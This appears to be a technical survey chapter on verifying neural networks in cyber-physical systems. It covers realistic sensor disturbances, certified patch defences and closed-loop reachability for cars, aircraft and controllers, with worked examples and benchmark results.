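This guarantee is weaker than a proof because it allows failures, as long as they are rare among random inputs. For the original braking network at epsilon = 0.81, at least 99% of random inputs are safe, yet a single FGSM step finds an input that stops the car from braking. The difference between random and adversarial inputs can be far larger for images. A conformal analysis of random noise could give an excellent result for a network like Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier, even though an attacker can always fool it.

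The 99.9% probability is an average over all the sets of 999 inputs that might have been drawn. For continuous outputs, the region computed from any one set has about a 37% chance of covering less than 99.9% of random inputs. Someone who wants to be 99.9% confident in the region they computed can claim only about 99.3% coverage.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If an engineer samples each pixel change independently and uniformly, the guarantee does not apply to glare or rain, which change many pixels together. A sound proof for the box needs no assumption about how likely each input is.

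For random sensor noise with a known distribution, a conformal guarantee may be all an engineer needs. It can also work for networks that sound methods cannot yet handle. Tumlin and colleagues apply it to large networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also takes a probabilistic approach to small input changes that make objects disappear from a detector's output. It covers the full detection pipeline, whereas the competition used a much smaller detector.

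The competition's scoring does not distinguish proofs from statistical guarantees. NNV's developers list the conformal method among those they prepared for the competition, so some of the 1,028 answers counted as proofs for NNV may be statistical. A buyer told that a network is "verified" therefore needs to ask whether the result covers every input in the set or only most inputs drawn at random from it.

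## Describing the disturbances that real sensors meet

The box of size epsilon suits small errors that affect each input value separately, such as electronic noise in a camera. It suits few physical attacks. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels by a lot. The box also suits fog, blur and knocks to the camera poorly, because they change nearly all the pixels together.

Fog shows the problem. In a simple model, it mixes each pixel's true brightness x with the brightness of the fog itself, A:

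seen brightness = t·x + (1 − t)·A

Here t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has brightness 0.2, the road behind has 0.6, A is 0.9 and t is 0.5. The coat then appears as 0.55 and the road as 0.75, so the pedestrian is fainter but still visible. A box around the clear image needs an epsilon of at least 0.35, or 89 steps on the usual scale of 255, to contain the foggy one. The best verifier in the 2026 competition often failed on small vision transformers with an epsilon of one step. A box that large also contains images in which the coat and road both have brightness 0.4, which makes the pedestrian invisible. No network could detect the pedestrian in every image in the box, although a good one might do so in the fog.

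### Changes with a few parameters

A better set is built from the physical cause of the change. As t falls from 1, the foggy image moves in a straight line from the clear image towards uniform grey. A star set (a centre plus weighted directions, with inequalities on the weights) can describe this line exactly with one direction. A brightness offset also needs one direction, with the same value at every pixel. For a change of exposure, the direction is the image itself. Motion blur is an average of shifted copies of the image, so each copy gets a weight, and the inequalities keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1. These descriptions ignore the clipping of pixel values at black and white, which a verifier has to model separately.

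Such sets can also make the proof easier. In the braking network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.4, suppose both readings share one calibration error b between −0.5 and 0.5, so that x1 = x2 = 1 + b. The difference neuron's input is then always 0, and a zonotope gives the exact lower bound on y, 0.6. With independent errors of the same size, the zonotope's bound was only 0.1.

Such a proof covers one image and every strength of the disturbance up to a stated limit, but it assumes that the model of the disturbance is right. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If half the light gets through from 40 metres, only a quarter gets through from 80, so a realistic fog set needs the distance at every pixel. The blur set above assumes the same blur everywhere, but a passing cyclist blurs differently from the road. Modelling disturbances accurately matters for security as well as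 for bad weather. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduced an attack that computes a natural-looking motion blur to fool image networks, and gave evidence that such blur could occur in the real world.

### Rotation and camera movement

Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but a star cannot describe it exactly because pixel brightness is not a linear function of the angle. As the picture turns, a pixel near an edge may go from black to white and then to grey. The verifier therefore needs bounds on each pixel's brightness. The simplest are the lowest and highest values the pixel reaches, but these form a box again, which includes images whose pixels correspond to different angles. Bounds that depend on the angle reduce this error because they use the same angle for every pixel.

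Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend such bounds from flat rotations of the picture to movements of the camera in three dimensions. They treat the scene as a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. A camera movement then sends the point (u0, v0) in the old image to a new horizontal position

u = (h1·u0 + h2·v0 + h3) / (h7·u0 + h8·v0 + h9)

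and a similar formula gives the vertical position. The numbers h1 to h9 depend on the movement, and the division produces the effects of perspective. Small turns matter a great deal here. With a focal length of 700 pixels, turning the camera by 1 degree shifts the centre of the picture by 12 pixels.

For each pixel, the method samples the brightness at several camera positions and fits straight lines just below and above the samples. The true brightness curve may still cross these lines between samples. To make the lines sound, the method uses a limit on how fast the brightness can change to bound how far the curve could cross them, and moves each line outwards by that amount.

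Durand and colleagues applied this to networks from the verification competition, with 100 images for each dataset:

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch of up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw of up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Shift of up to 1 m, in each of three directions | 50–73% | 21–83% | 0% |

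*Share of images proved robust.*

The zeros for traffic signs are weak evidence about camera movement in particular, because no tool in the 2026 competition could prove the traffic-sign networks robust even in the smallest box, and 178 of Durand and colleagues' checks on signs timed out. The results for digits are more informative, as the share proved robust fell from 76% for a yaw of up to 1 degree to 41% for 4 degrees and zero for 10.

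They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. By comparison, an aircraft landing at 60 metres per second moves 2 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. Nobody had trained this classifier for robustness, so a better one may exist. The bounds also include some images that no camera position would produce, and these may cause a proof to fail.

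The flat-scene assumption rules out many street scenes. If the camera moves sideways, a pedestrian shifts against the parked cars behind and hides different parts of them. The formula holds for any scene if the camera only turns. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, avoids the assumption by using a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of object in images of 32 by 56 pixels. The developers moved a virtual camera and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges form a box that any verifier can read, but the box doesn't record how the pixel values change together.

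In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Robots meet far larger movements. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a set of tests for robot arms, puts a camera offset of 6 centimetres and 6 degrees near the limit of typical working conditions. That is 6,000 times MetaRoom's shift and 24,000 times its rotation. In simulated tests in *M-WAM* (2026), raising the cameras by 5 centimetres cut the success rates of existing robot programs by 39 to 57 percentage points, and that of the paper's new program by 6.6 points. Dimming the images to 30% of their brightness cut the existing programs' rates by only 7 to 12 points. For those programs, camera movement, which is the hardest change to write as a star, did much more damage than dimming, which is the easiest.

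*Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on every image a camera could record from a continuous range of positions. Its scenes consist of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs of a real place. The bounds hold only for the fitted scene, so a proof based on them would not cover a car that parked there after the photographs were taken.

### Patches in unknown positions

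If the patch's location is known, the set of possible images is simple to describe. Pixels inside the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, and the others stay fixed. But a 32 by 32 pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and each would need its own proof.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, handle all positions in one problem. They divide the image into small groups of pixels. The attacker may alter at most k groups, each by a straight-line (L2) distance of up to epsilon. The yes-or-no choice of groups makes the exact problem slow, so they replace it with a limit on the total:

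sum of the changes to all groups ≤ k × epsilon

This set contains every permitted attack, so a proof for it is sound. It is also tight. Suppose the braking network's two readings are both 1, and the attacker can change either one, but not both, by up to 0.5. The lowest possible sum of the readings is then 1.5, and the limit on the total change gives the same value. A circle of radius 0.5 around the input gives 1.29, and a box gives 1.0.

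In tests on images of 5 by 5 pixels, solving the exact problem took up to 116 seconds, while solving the relaxed one took less than a tenth of a second. The relaxed answer was on average only 0.34% higher than the exact one. On full-size digits, with one group of four pixels under attack, the new method proved that a small network trained to resist attack was robust on 91 of 100 images, compared with 70 for the best older method.

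That comparison favours the new method, because the older ones had to cover changes across the whole image. Even so, on a larger network with ordinary training, two older methods verified 84% of images, against 69% for the new one. Each proof also ruled out only one wrong label.

The tested changes are also much weaker than those a real sticker would cause. Turning four black pixels white is a change of size 2 in the L2 norm, whereas the largest epsilon in these tests was 0.3. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small, fully connected networks and that their fixed grid may not match the shape of a real patch.

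### Defences that cover the patch

Certified patch defences allow any colours inside the patch, which is much closer to what attackers do. Many of them run the network on several copies of the image, each with a different area masked. The designer chooses the masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For the image above, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough if the patch is 32 pixels wide.

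Suppose the network recognises a stop sign in all 36 masked copies of a clean image. Wherever an attacker adds a patch, one mask hides it entirely. That masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean image, so the network still reports a stop sign there. If the patch changes the answer for the unmasked image, the two answers disagree and the system can raise an alarm. This holds for every patch of that size, including patches designed by someone who knows the defence.

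The guarantee applies only to images that pass the masked test. A distant stop sign may fail because it is small enough for one mask to hide it completely. Earlier detection methods could not certify an image if the network misclassified it or gave its masked copies different labels. The method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) can certify some of these images.

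Other recent work reduces the computation that certified defences need or extends where they can be used. *CertMask* (2025) constructs a provably sufficient set of masks while limiting their overlap. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future research. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defences to networks that assign several labels to one image. Its certification step is used only for evaluation, so it would not show whether the current frame has a guarantee while a car is driving. *MRCert* (2026) aims to provide certification after deployment for images that already contain a patch.

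An alarm also leaves the car with a decision to make. Someone who wants it to stop may be content to trigger the alarm.

### Images from a learned generator

A verifier can also describe realistic images with a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. Connecting the generator to the network under test forms one larger network whose inputs are those numbers, and standard tools can search a box around them.

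The competition's cGAN benchmark does this for a camera that looks at a vehicle ahead. The generator produces an image from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from that image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of the true distance. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Another benchmark generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. A third generates a taxiing aircraft's view of the runway, which can also feed a controller in a closed loop.

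These proofs cover a wide range of changes using few inputs, but they apply only to images that the generator can produce. If its training photographs contained no snow, it will probably produce none. Even in good weather, hardly any real photograph matches a generated one at every pixel, so strictly the proofs cover almost no image that a camera will record. The cGAN test is also weaker because the same training produced both the generator and the network that estimates the distance, so the property can hold even if both have learned the same wrong scale.

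### Signals and video

Many cyber-physical systems read a history of measurements rather than a single one. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) writes this history as a table, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each time step, and builds a star around it. Representing independent noise takes one direction per table entry. A constant error in one sensor takes a single direction, with a 1 in every column of that sensor's row, and steady drift takes a single direction with the values 1, 2, 3 and so on along the row.

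The Collins benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has three networks that take sensor readings over a time window and estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The robustness cases let between 2 and 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs change by 5% to 40%. These limits represent a faulty sensor much better than a change of 1/255 to every pixel represents a sticker. Other cases require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading rises, or to stay in an expected range.

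Tumlin and colleagues ran the approximate star method of NNV3, the 2026 version of the NNV tool, on all 62 cases. It proved the property in 10, found counterexamples in 47 and left 5 undecided, taking 0.29 seconds per case on average. Verifying such networks is therefore practical. But a proof that covers faults in some sensor readings does not cover faults in others, so an engineer still has to decide which sensors could fail together.

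NNV3 extends the star set to other kinds of data by changing what the centre and directions are. In a VolumeStar, the centre and each direction are whole videos, and a direction can change one pixel in one frame or the same pixel in every frame. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a classifier of four-frame videos of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 to every pixel. At each size, NNV3 proved 7 of 10 videos robust, in 35 to 38 seconds on average, and left the other 3 undecided.

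This test still used a box, so each pixel could flicker independently from frame to frame. A printed patch stays the same while its image grows and moves, so describing it would need a different set of directions. The sequence is also short. Four frames at 20 frames a second last a fifth of a second, and each added frame requires more directions and memory.

### Power grids

The competition's power-flow benchmark uses networks that predict how generators should meet demand. A second part of each network calculates how much the prediction violates the grid's constraints, such as limits on voltage or line power. The verifier must prove that no violation exceeds a tolerance when the loads change slightly.

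The developers admit that their perturbation "does not exactly match physical laws". They chose its size partly by checking that a simple PGD attack did not easily find a failure, which makes for a good contest but leaves the size unrelated to the measurement errors of real meters.

GraphStar, another part of NNV3, handles neural networks that follow the layout of a power grid. Its centre and directions hold values for each node and connection, but the layout stays fixed, so a line that trips needs a new analysis. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on a standard grid model with 24 nodes, using three network designs and ten examples for each. They changed the active and reactive power at the nodes by between 0.00001 and 0.01 and checked whether the predicted voltages stayed within limits. They measured the share of voltages that the tool could verify as within limits. The remainder combines proven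 violations with undecided cases, so the results do not show how many voltages were unsafe. They present the test as showing that one method can handle all three designs, not as evidence about larger grids.

The test took its perturbations from the competition benchmark, but an intruder would use the undetectable changes described earlier, Hc. A star can describe these exactly, with the columns of the grid matrix H as its directions. For two meters on the same line, the direction is (1, 1), and weights between −10 and 10 cover every false change of up to 10 megawatts that keeps the meters in agreement. Tools exist for proving robustness over this set, but the power-grid tests in NNV3 and the competition did not use it.

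### Uncertain weights

Some disturbances come from rounding a network's weights rather than from a sensor. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. With 8 bits, a weight can take 256 values, and rounding moves it by up to half the gap between neighboring values, or about 0.2% of the range.

NNV3's ModelStar represents this error in the weights as a set. If only one layer has uncertain weights and the input is fixed, the layer's output changes linearly with each weight, so the star set is exact through that layer. If several layers have uncertain weights, their errors multiply one another and the tool has to over-approximate.

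Tumlin and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers. When the weights in one layer could be off by up to 0.2% of their range, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, while a rival method, Certificated-Robust, proved it for 13. Images without a proof are undecided, so the difference reflects how tight each method's bounds are. The test altered one layer at a time, but a network stored in 8 bits has rounding errors in every layer. Hardware faults can also cause far larger errors than rounding does. Flipping the most significant bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by about half its range, which is about 250 times the 0.2% error in this test.

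### Laser scans and labels for every pixel

Work on LiDAR is further from practice. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies networks that recognise single objects from point clouds. The method splits each cloud into parts according to how finely the shape varies, classifies each part and takes a majority vote. A change cannot alter the label if it affects too few parts to overturn the vote.

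An L2 limit bounds the combined movement of all the points. If 1,000 points each move by 1 centimetre, the L2 norm of the change is 0.32 metres, but if a false echo moves a single point by 10 metres, the norm is 10 metres. The guarantee therefore suits measurement noise much better than an attack, and it does not cover points that an attacker adds or removes.

Segmentation networks label every pixel, so a verifier has to bound thousands of outputs together. Tumlin and colleagues therefore use the conformal sampling method described earlier. They also tried it on three of the competition's 72 object-detection cases, with pixel changes of up to 1/255. All three passed, each taking about two minutes and 9,230 samples. The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of new random inputs produce outputs inside the computed region.

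Sampling has an advantage for the disturbances in this section because it needs no star or box to represent them. An engineer could draw images from a fog or camera simulator and get the same kind of guarantee, though that guarantee would still allow rare failures.

### How far the verified sets are from real attacks

The physical attacks described earlier can be set beside the nearest set that the methods above can handle:

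| Attack | Nearest set | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | One patch of known size, any colours | Patches larger than expected; most images with small objects |
| Camouflage over a whole car | Small changes to every pixel | Large changes that follow the car's shape |
| Stripes that mislead a stereo camera | None | The matching step that runs before any network |
| False laser echoes | Small movements of existing points | Added and missing points |
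| Coordinated false meter readings | Small independent changes | Large changes that fit the grid's equations |

More computing power would close only part of this gap. For the meter readings, the main task is to specify the right set of disturbances. For stereo cameras and LiDAR, the verifier would need a model of the signal processing as well as the network. The runway classifier may need retraining, since no verifier can prove a property that is false. Real attacks also combine disturbances. In camera images, the angle and lighting of a patch change, and a set that covers the patch and these changes together is much larger than any tested here.

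The simpler proofs, such as those over a realistic range of fog or camera angles, are still useful evidence about accidents, even if the model of the disturbance is slightly wrong. Fog and loose camera mounts aren't chosen to exploit the model's errors, but an attacker can choose a disturbance that the engineer left out. Among the methods here, masking comes closest to dealing with this because it makes no assumption about what the patch looks like, though an attacker can still use a bigger patch than the method allows for.

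## From a robust network to a safe closed loop

Even if an engineer has described a sensor's disturbances perfectly, a proof that a network is locally robust to them covers only one output at one moment. Whether a car crashes depends on a long series of outputs and on how the car moves between them.

### Robust networks that crash and fragile ones that do not

Local robustness does not guarantee safety. A controller that ignores its sensors and never brakes is locally robust at every input, for any epsilon, because its output never changes, but it will hit any obstacle in its path.

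Outputs that are acceptable one at a time can also be dangerous in sequence. ACAS Xu's rule 3, for example, allows a strong turn to either side when another aircraft is close ahead. A network that switched between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy the rule, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder.

Small permitted errors can add up too. Suppose a proof guarantees that a car's acceleration stays within 0.1 metres per second squared of the correct value. If the error stays at that limit in the same direction, the car is 5 metres out of position after 10 seconds and 20 metres after 20. A controller that measures the gap to the car ahead will correct this drift, but one that follows a fixed speed plan will not, even though the same robustness proof could hold for both.

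Conversely, a fragile output may do no harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose it is 60 metres from an obstacle, at the point where its network switches from "don't brake" to "brake". The robustness radius there is close to zero, since a tiny change in a sensor reading can flip the output. But the car has 35 metres to spare, and braking a tenth of a second late uses only 2 of them.

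Local robustness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A safety proof has to include the plant.

### Following a set of states around the loop

Closed-loop reachability extends the analysis of a single network to the whole cycle of sensing, acting and moving:

1. Start with a set of plant states, such as a range of distances and speeds.
2. Work out every sensor reading these states can produce, including any sensor error.
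3. Compute a set that contains every action the network can choose for those readings.
4. Use the plant's equations to find every state that can result by the end of the control period.
5. Check whether any of the states reached is unsafe. If not, return to step 2 with the new set, until the time limit.

If the sets never touch an unsafe state, the system is safe for that length of time from every state in the starting set. If an over-approximated set touches one, the result is "unknown", as it is for a single network.

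A car that steers towards the centre of its lane makes a simple example. Let x be its sideways distance from the centre in metres, and let the network move it by u = −0.5x in each step. (A ReLU network can compute this exactly, as ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x).) The plant's equation is

next x = x + u

If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that stores only these two ranges adds them and concludes that the next x lies between −1.5 and 1.5. In reality the next x is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5:

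| Step | True range of x | Range from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |

The intervals allow a car that is 1 metre to the left to steer further left, which this network never does. An exact star analysis excludes this case because the state and the action depend on the same variable, a. If x = a, then u = −0.5a, and the next x is 0.5a.

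Sensor error enters at step 2. If the network reads x + e instead of x, the car moves by −0.5(x + e), so

next x = 0.5x − 0.5e

With an error of up to 0.2 metres either way, a range of ±r becomes ±(0.5r + 0.1) after one step. Starting from ±1, the range shrinks to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3, and approaches ±0.2. These ranges hold even if an attacker chooses a different error at every step, so they cover every attack that shifts the reading by at most 0.2 metres, however long it lasts.

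Robustness analysis provides one part of this calculation, a bound on the network's action for a box of readings. The plant's equations then determine whether the effects die out or build up. Here they die out because each step halves the car's distance from the centre. If each step instead multiplied the distance by 1.1, an error of 0.1 metres per step could push the car 5.7 metres off course in 20 steps.

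### Why the sets grow and what limits them

Each step encloses the true set in a simpler shape, and the next step starts from that shape, which includes states the system can never reach. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, call this the wrapping effect. They point out that tight analyses of the network and the plant can still give a loose result after a few steps if a tool only passes ranges from one to the other.

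They also prove a limit on how far apart two starting states can drift. Within one control period, after time t,

distance apart ≤ (1 + Lu·Ln·t) × e^(Lx·t) × starting distance

Lx and Lu limit how strongly the plant's rate of change responds to its state and to the controller's action, respectively, and Ln limits how strongly the network's output responds to its input. If Lx is 1 per second, Lu·Ln is 2 and the control period is 0.1 seconds, the distance can grow by a factor of 1.33 each period, or about 17 each second.

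A more robust network, with a smaller Ln, lowers this limit. But even if Ln were 0, the factor e^(Lx·t) would remain, because the plant itself can drive states apart. The limit is also pessimistic, since it is the same whether the network steers towards the lane centre or away from it.

A controller that pulls nearby states together helps keep the computed sets small, because it also shrinks some of the error from earlier steps. A verifier can help by preserving the link between state and action, using star sets or polynomials, or by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces. However, halving the range of each variable in a 12-variable system gives 4,096 pieces.

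Zhang and colleagues built DeepNNC, which treats the whole loop, from the starting state to the state at time t, as one function instead of passing sets from step to step. It bounds this function with Lipschitz constants, as Ruan and colleagues did for single networks. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues found DeepNNC to be on average 37 to 768 times as fast as three earlier tools. However, DeepNNC estimates the Lipschitz constants locally, and an estimate that is too low would make the result unsound.

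### Emergency braking

An early application to a realistic task came from Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. They trained a network in the CARLA simulator to stop a car behind a stationary vehicle. It has hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, reads the distance and the speed, and sets the brake force 15 times a second. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts brake force and speed into an acceleration u. The plant's equations are

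next distance = distance − speed/15

next speed = speed + u/15

The second network makes the analysis difficult because one of its inputs is the speed and the other is a brake force that the first network computed partly from that same speed. Methods based on intervals and polyhedra did not preserve this dependence, and their sets became useless after two steps. Exact stars tracked the car for 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of driving, in 831 seconds of computing. Merging all the stars into one box after each step reduced the computing time to 104 seconds and was almost as precise, which suggests that the dependences within each step mattered more than those between steps.

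The safety rule required that, at every step, full braking could still prevent a collision. Tran and colleagues proved that this held for the first 4 seconds when the car started 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. In a simulated run from almost the same state, the car stopped 1.9 metres from the obstacle after 8.5 seconds, so the proof covers less than half of the manoeuvre.

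They then raised the starting speed for each range of distances until the verifier could no longer prove safety over 50 steps:

| Starting distance (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Highest speed at which full braking would avoid a crash (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 38.7 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 47.4 |

*The last column uses the nearest distance in each range and Tran and colleagues' estimate that a car at speed v stops in v²/25 metres.*

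Speeds between the two columns are not necessarily dangerous, because the computed sets may be too loose. But the learned controller may also brake too late from those states. Every training run began about 100 metres from the obstacle at 25 to 28 metres per second, so training did little to teach the network how to respond at high speed close to it.

The analysis assumes that the network receives the exact distance and speed. In a real car, these would come from a radar or a camera, and step 2 would have to include their errors.

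### Fragile networks in a collision-avoidance system

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues tested one set of networks for both local robustness and closed-loop safety. They trained 50 networks to imitate a 2-gigabyte table from an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS Xu for small drones. Together the networks take up 792 kilobytes and match the table's advice in 94.4% of its states.

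The robustness test grouped neighbouring points with the same advice in the table into boxes, leaving gaps where the advice should change. A verifier then checked whether the network gave the table's advice throughout each box. It divided each box that failed into smaller ones to measure how much of the box's volume was robust. The test therefore checked agreement with the table as well as stability.

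They excluded five networks whose advice never needs to change and sampled about 1% of the boxes for the other 45. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the tested volume and the worst in 67.03%, and every network had counterexamples.

The closed-loop analysis divided the possible positions and headings of the other aircraft, the intruder, into 34.6 million cells. A verifier found every piece of advice the network could give in each cell, and the equations of motion determined which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. The analysis began 100 seconds before the two aircraft would reach the same height. A near mid-air collision means they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally at that moment.

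The analysis was inconclusive on a grid of 6.9 million cells, but on a finer grid it proved that the aircraft would always be at least 1,000 feet apart. Wrong advice in a small region need not cause a collision, because it lasts only while the aircraft is in that region, and new advice follows every second.

That proof assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. Irfan and colleagues also allowed both turn rates to be slightly off:

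| Turn-rate error (degrees per second) | Separation proved for the networks (ft) | Separation proved for the original table (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 |

At an error of 0.2 degrees per second, which is modest compared with a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second, the proof fails for both the networks and the table. Because the grid may include impossible flights, this failure does not show that either system is unsafe, and the larger numbers for the networks do not show that they are safer than the table. When both aircraft started far apart at the same height, the proofs held for larger errors, and the networks kept the aircraft at least 820 feet apart even with an error of 0.5 degrees per second.

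The study supports the claim that a network can be both fragile and safe, but less directly than it seems. The robustness test covered the whole range of speeds, whereas the closed-loop safety proof covered only one of the table's 72 speed combinations, with the drone at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be at speeds the proof did not cover.

### When the plant is the network

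The same methods work when the controller is ordinary code and a neural network predicts how the plant responds. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) searches such systems for sequences of individually harmless decisions that end in a dangerous state. The code for its engine controller has four branches, so ten steps allow 4^10, or about a million, sequences.

RampoNN first calculates the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then follows these ranges through the plant network and discards whole families of sequences once it has shown they are safe. Finally, it uses a random search through simulations to look for real failures among the remaining sequences.

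The plant network only approximates the plant, so the tool enlarges the reachable set at each step by a bound on the prediction error. The user must supply this bound, and the results are only as reliable as the bound. The network's average error on test data would not be enough, because the bound must hold in every state the analysis covers.

The final search can model sensor error by adding a false signal to the controller's measurements. It can therefore find an attack on the sensors, but it cannot prove that none exists.

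To keep the sets small, Tsujio and colleagues replaced the ReLU with adjustable polynomials whose coefficients directly give upper and lower bounds. For a water tank, the computed set was 1.9 times as large as the range found by sampling, compared with 4.2 times for a ReLU network with the same layers. For the engine, the ratios for one large network were about 20 with the polynomials and about 18,700 with the ReLU. Part of this difference may come from training, because the large ReLU network was also much less accurate.

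The engine controller had to keep the speed below 100 miles per hour or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. RampoNN took 40 seconds to find a failure in a simple version of the code. The developers added a branch for speeds above 80, and in about a minute the tool found a new failure, in which the car spent five steps in normal mode and five in the new one. After a second correction, a 17-minute run found no failures. This is not a complete proof, because some sequences remained undecided and a random search can miss failures.

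### The ARCH-COMP tasks

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition that compares tools for closed-loop verification without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural network controllers, which had four tools and the same 12 tasks as in 2025. One of the tools, CORA, first runs random simulations to look for a failure. If it finds one, it confirms the failure with reachability analysis, because simulations contain numerical errors. Otherwise it tries to prove that no failure can occur.

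The 12 tasks contain 23 cases for CORA. It proved 14, including one for a reduced starting set, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. These are some of them:

| Task | Requirement | Result | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | Proved | 3.2 |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | Reach a set height and stay there, within 5 s | Proved | 33 |
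| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Proved | 412 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | The same | Proved | 2.3 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Hold it almost still from 8 s to 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 |
| Airplane | Keep its position and angles within limits for 2 s | Violated | 6.8 |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Undecided | 95 |

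The cruise-control result shows how much faster these tools have become. In 2019, Tran and colleagues proved the same requirement for a network of the same size, but they had to split the starting range into ten slices, and the proof took 51 minutes in total. In 2026, CORA took about 3 seconds, although on a different computer.

Training also had a large effect on proof time. The two navigation controllers have the same layout, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Its safety proof took less than a hundredth of the time of the other's, and CORA had to divide the starting set repeatedly only for the ordinary controller. Robustness therefore helps with a safety proof but cannot replace one. In a double-pendulum task, CORA found a violation for the controller labelled "more robust" and could not decide whether the "less robust" one was safe, though the "more robust"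 one had to stay within narrower limits.

The results for docking and the cart show how strongly a proof depends on the starting set. For the cart, CORA reduced the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40%, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking task, the simulated spacecraft behaved well, but the reachable set "explodes over time". The margin was small from the start, because at the nearest permitted point the spacecraft could start at up to 0.396 metres per second, and the speed limit there is 0.403.

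The requirement also affects what a violation means. Five of the seven violations came from a task in which an aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. When the ten seconds end, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so these violations are not collisions.

The controllers in all 12 tasks are small and receive the plant's state directly, with no camera or sensor error. One task adds a tiny disturbance to a vehicle's acceleration.

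### A camera in the loop

Step 2 requires knowing every reading that a set of states can produce. This is trivial for an ideal speedometer, whose reading equals the speed. But an image depends on the light, the weather, the road surface and every object in view, and no equation gives the pixels from the car's position and speed.

One solution is to treat the camera and its network as a single sensor with a bounded error. If the estimated distance is always within 2 metres of the true distance, the analysis can proceed as in the lane example. The 2-metre bound is hard to justify, because tests on recorded images can suggest a bound but cannot prove that it holds for other images.

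Another solution is to replace the camera with an image generator, as in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark mentioned earlier. Ladner and colleagues say that the benchmark's network comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller then uses the generated image to choose an action.

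Together, the generator and the controller form one network with only four inputs. A verifier can treat it like any other controller that reads the plant's state, so the five steps apply without change. At each step, the two numbers for the surroundings can vary over their whole range, as the sensor error did in the lane example.

The benchmark itself checks a part of this process. Researchers approximated the combined network with a set of linear formulas, one for each region of states, and each formula comes with a margin of error. The verifier has to prove that the network stays within the margin:

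A·x + b + lower margin ≤ network's output ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

If this holds in every region, a closed-loop analysis can replace the network with the linear formulas and their margins, which makes each step much easier.

As with other generators, a safety proof would hold only for images this generator can produce, and two numbers cannot describe every shadow, puddle, skid mark and parked vehicle. The generator must also produce the right view for each position. If its images show the centre line half a metre too far to the left, the verifier will analyse an aircraft that steers differently from the real one.

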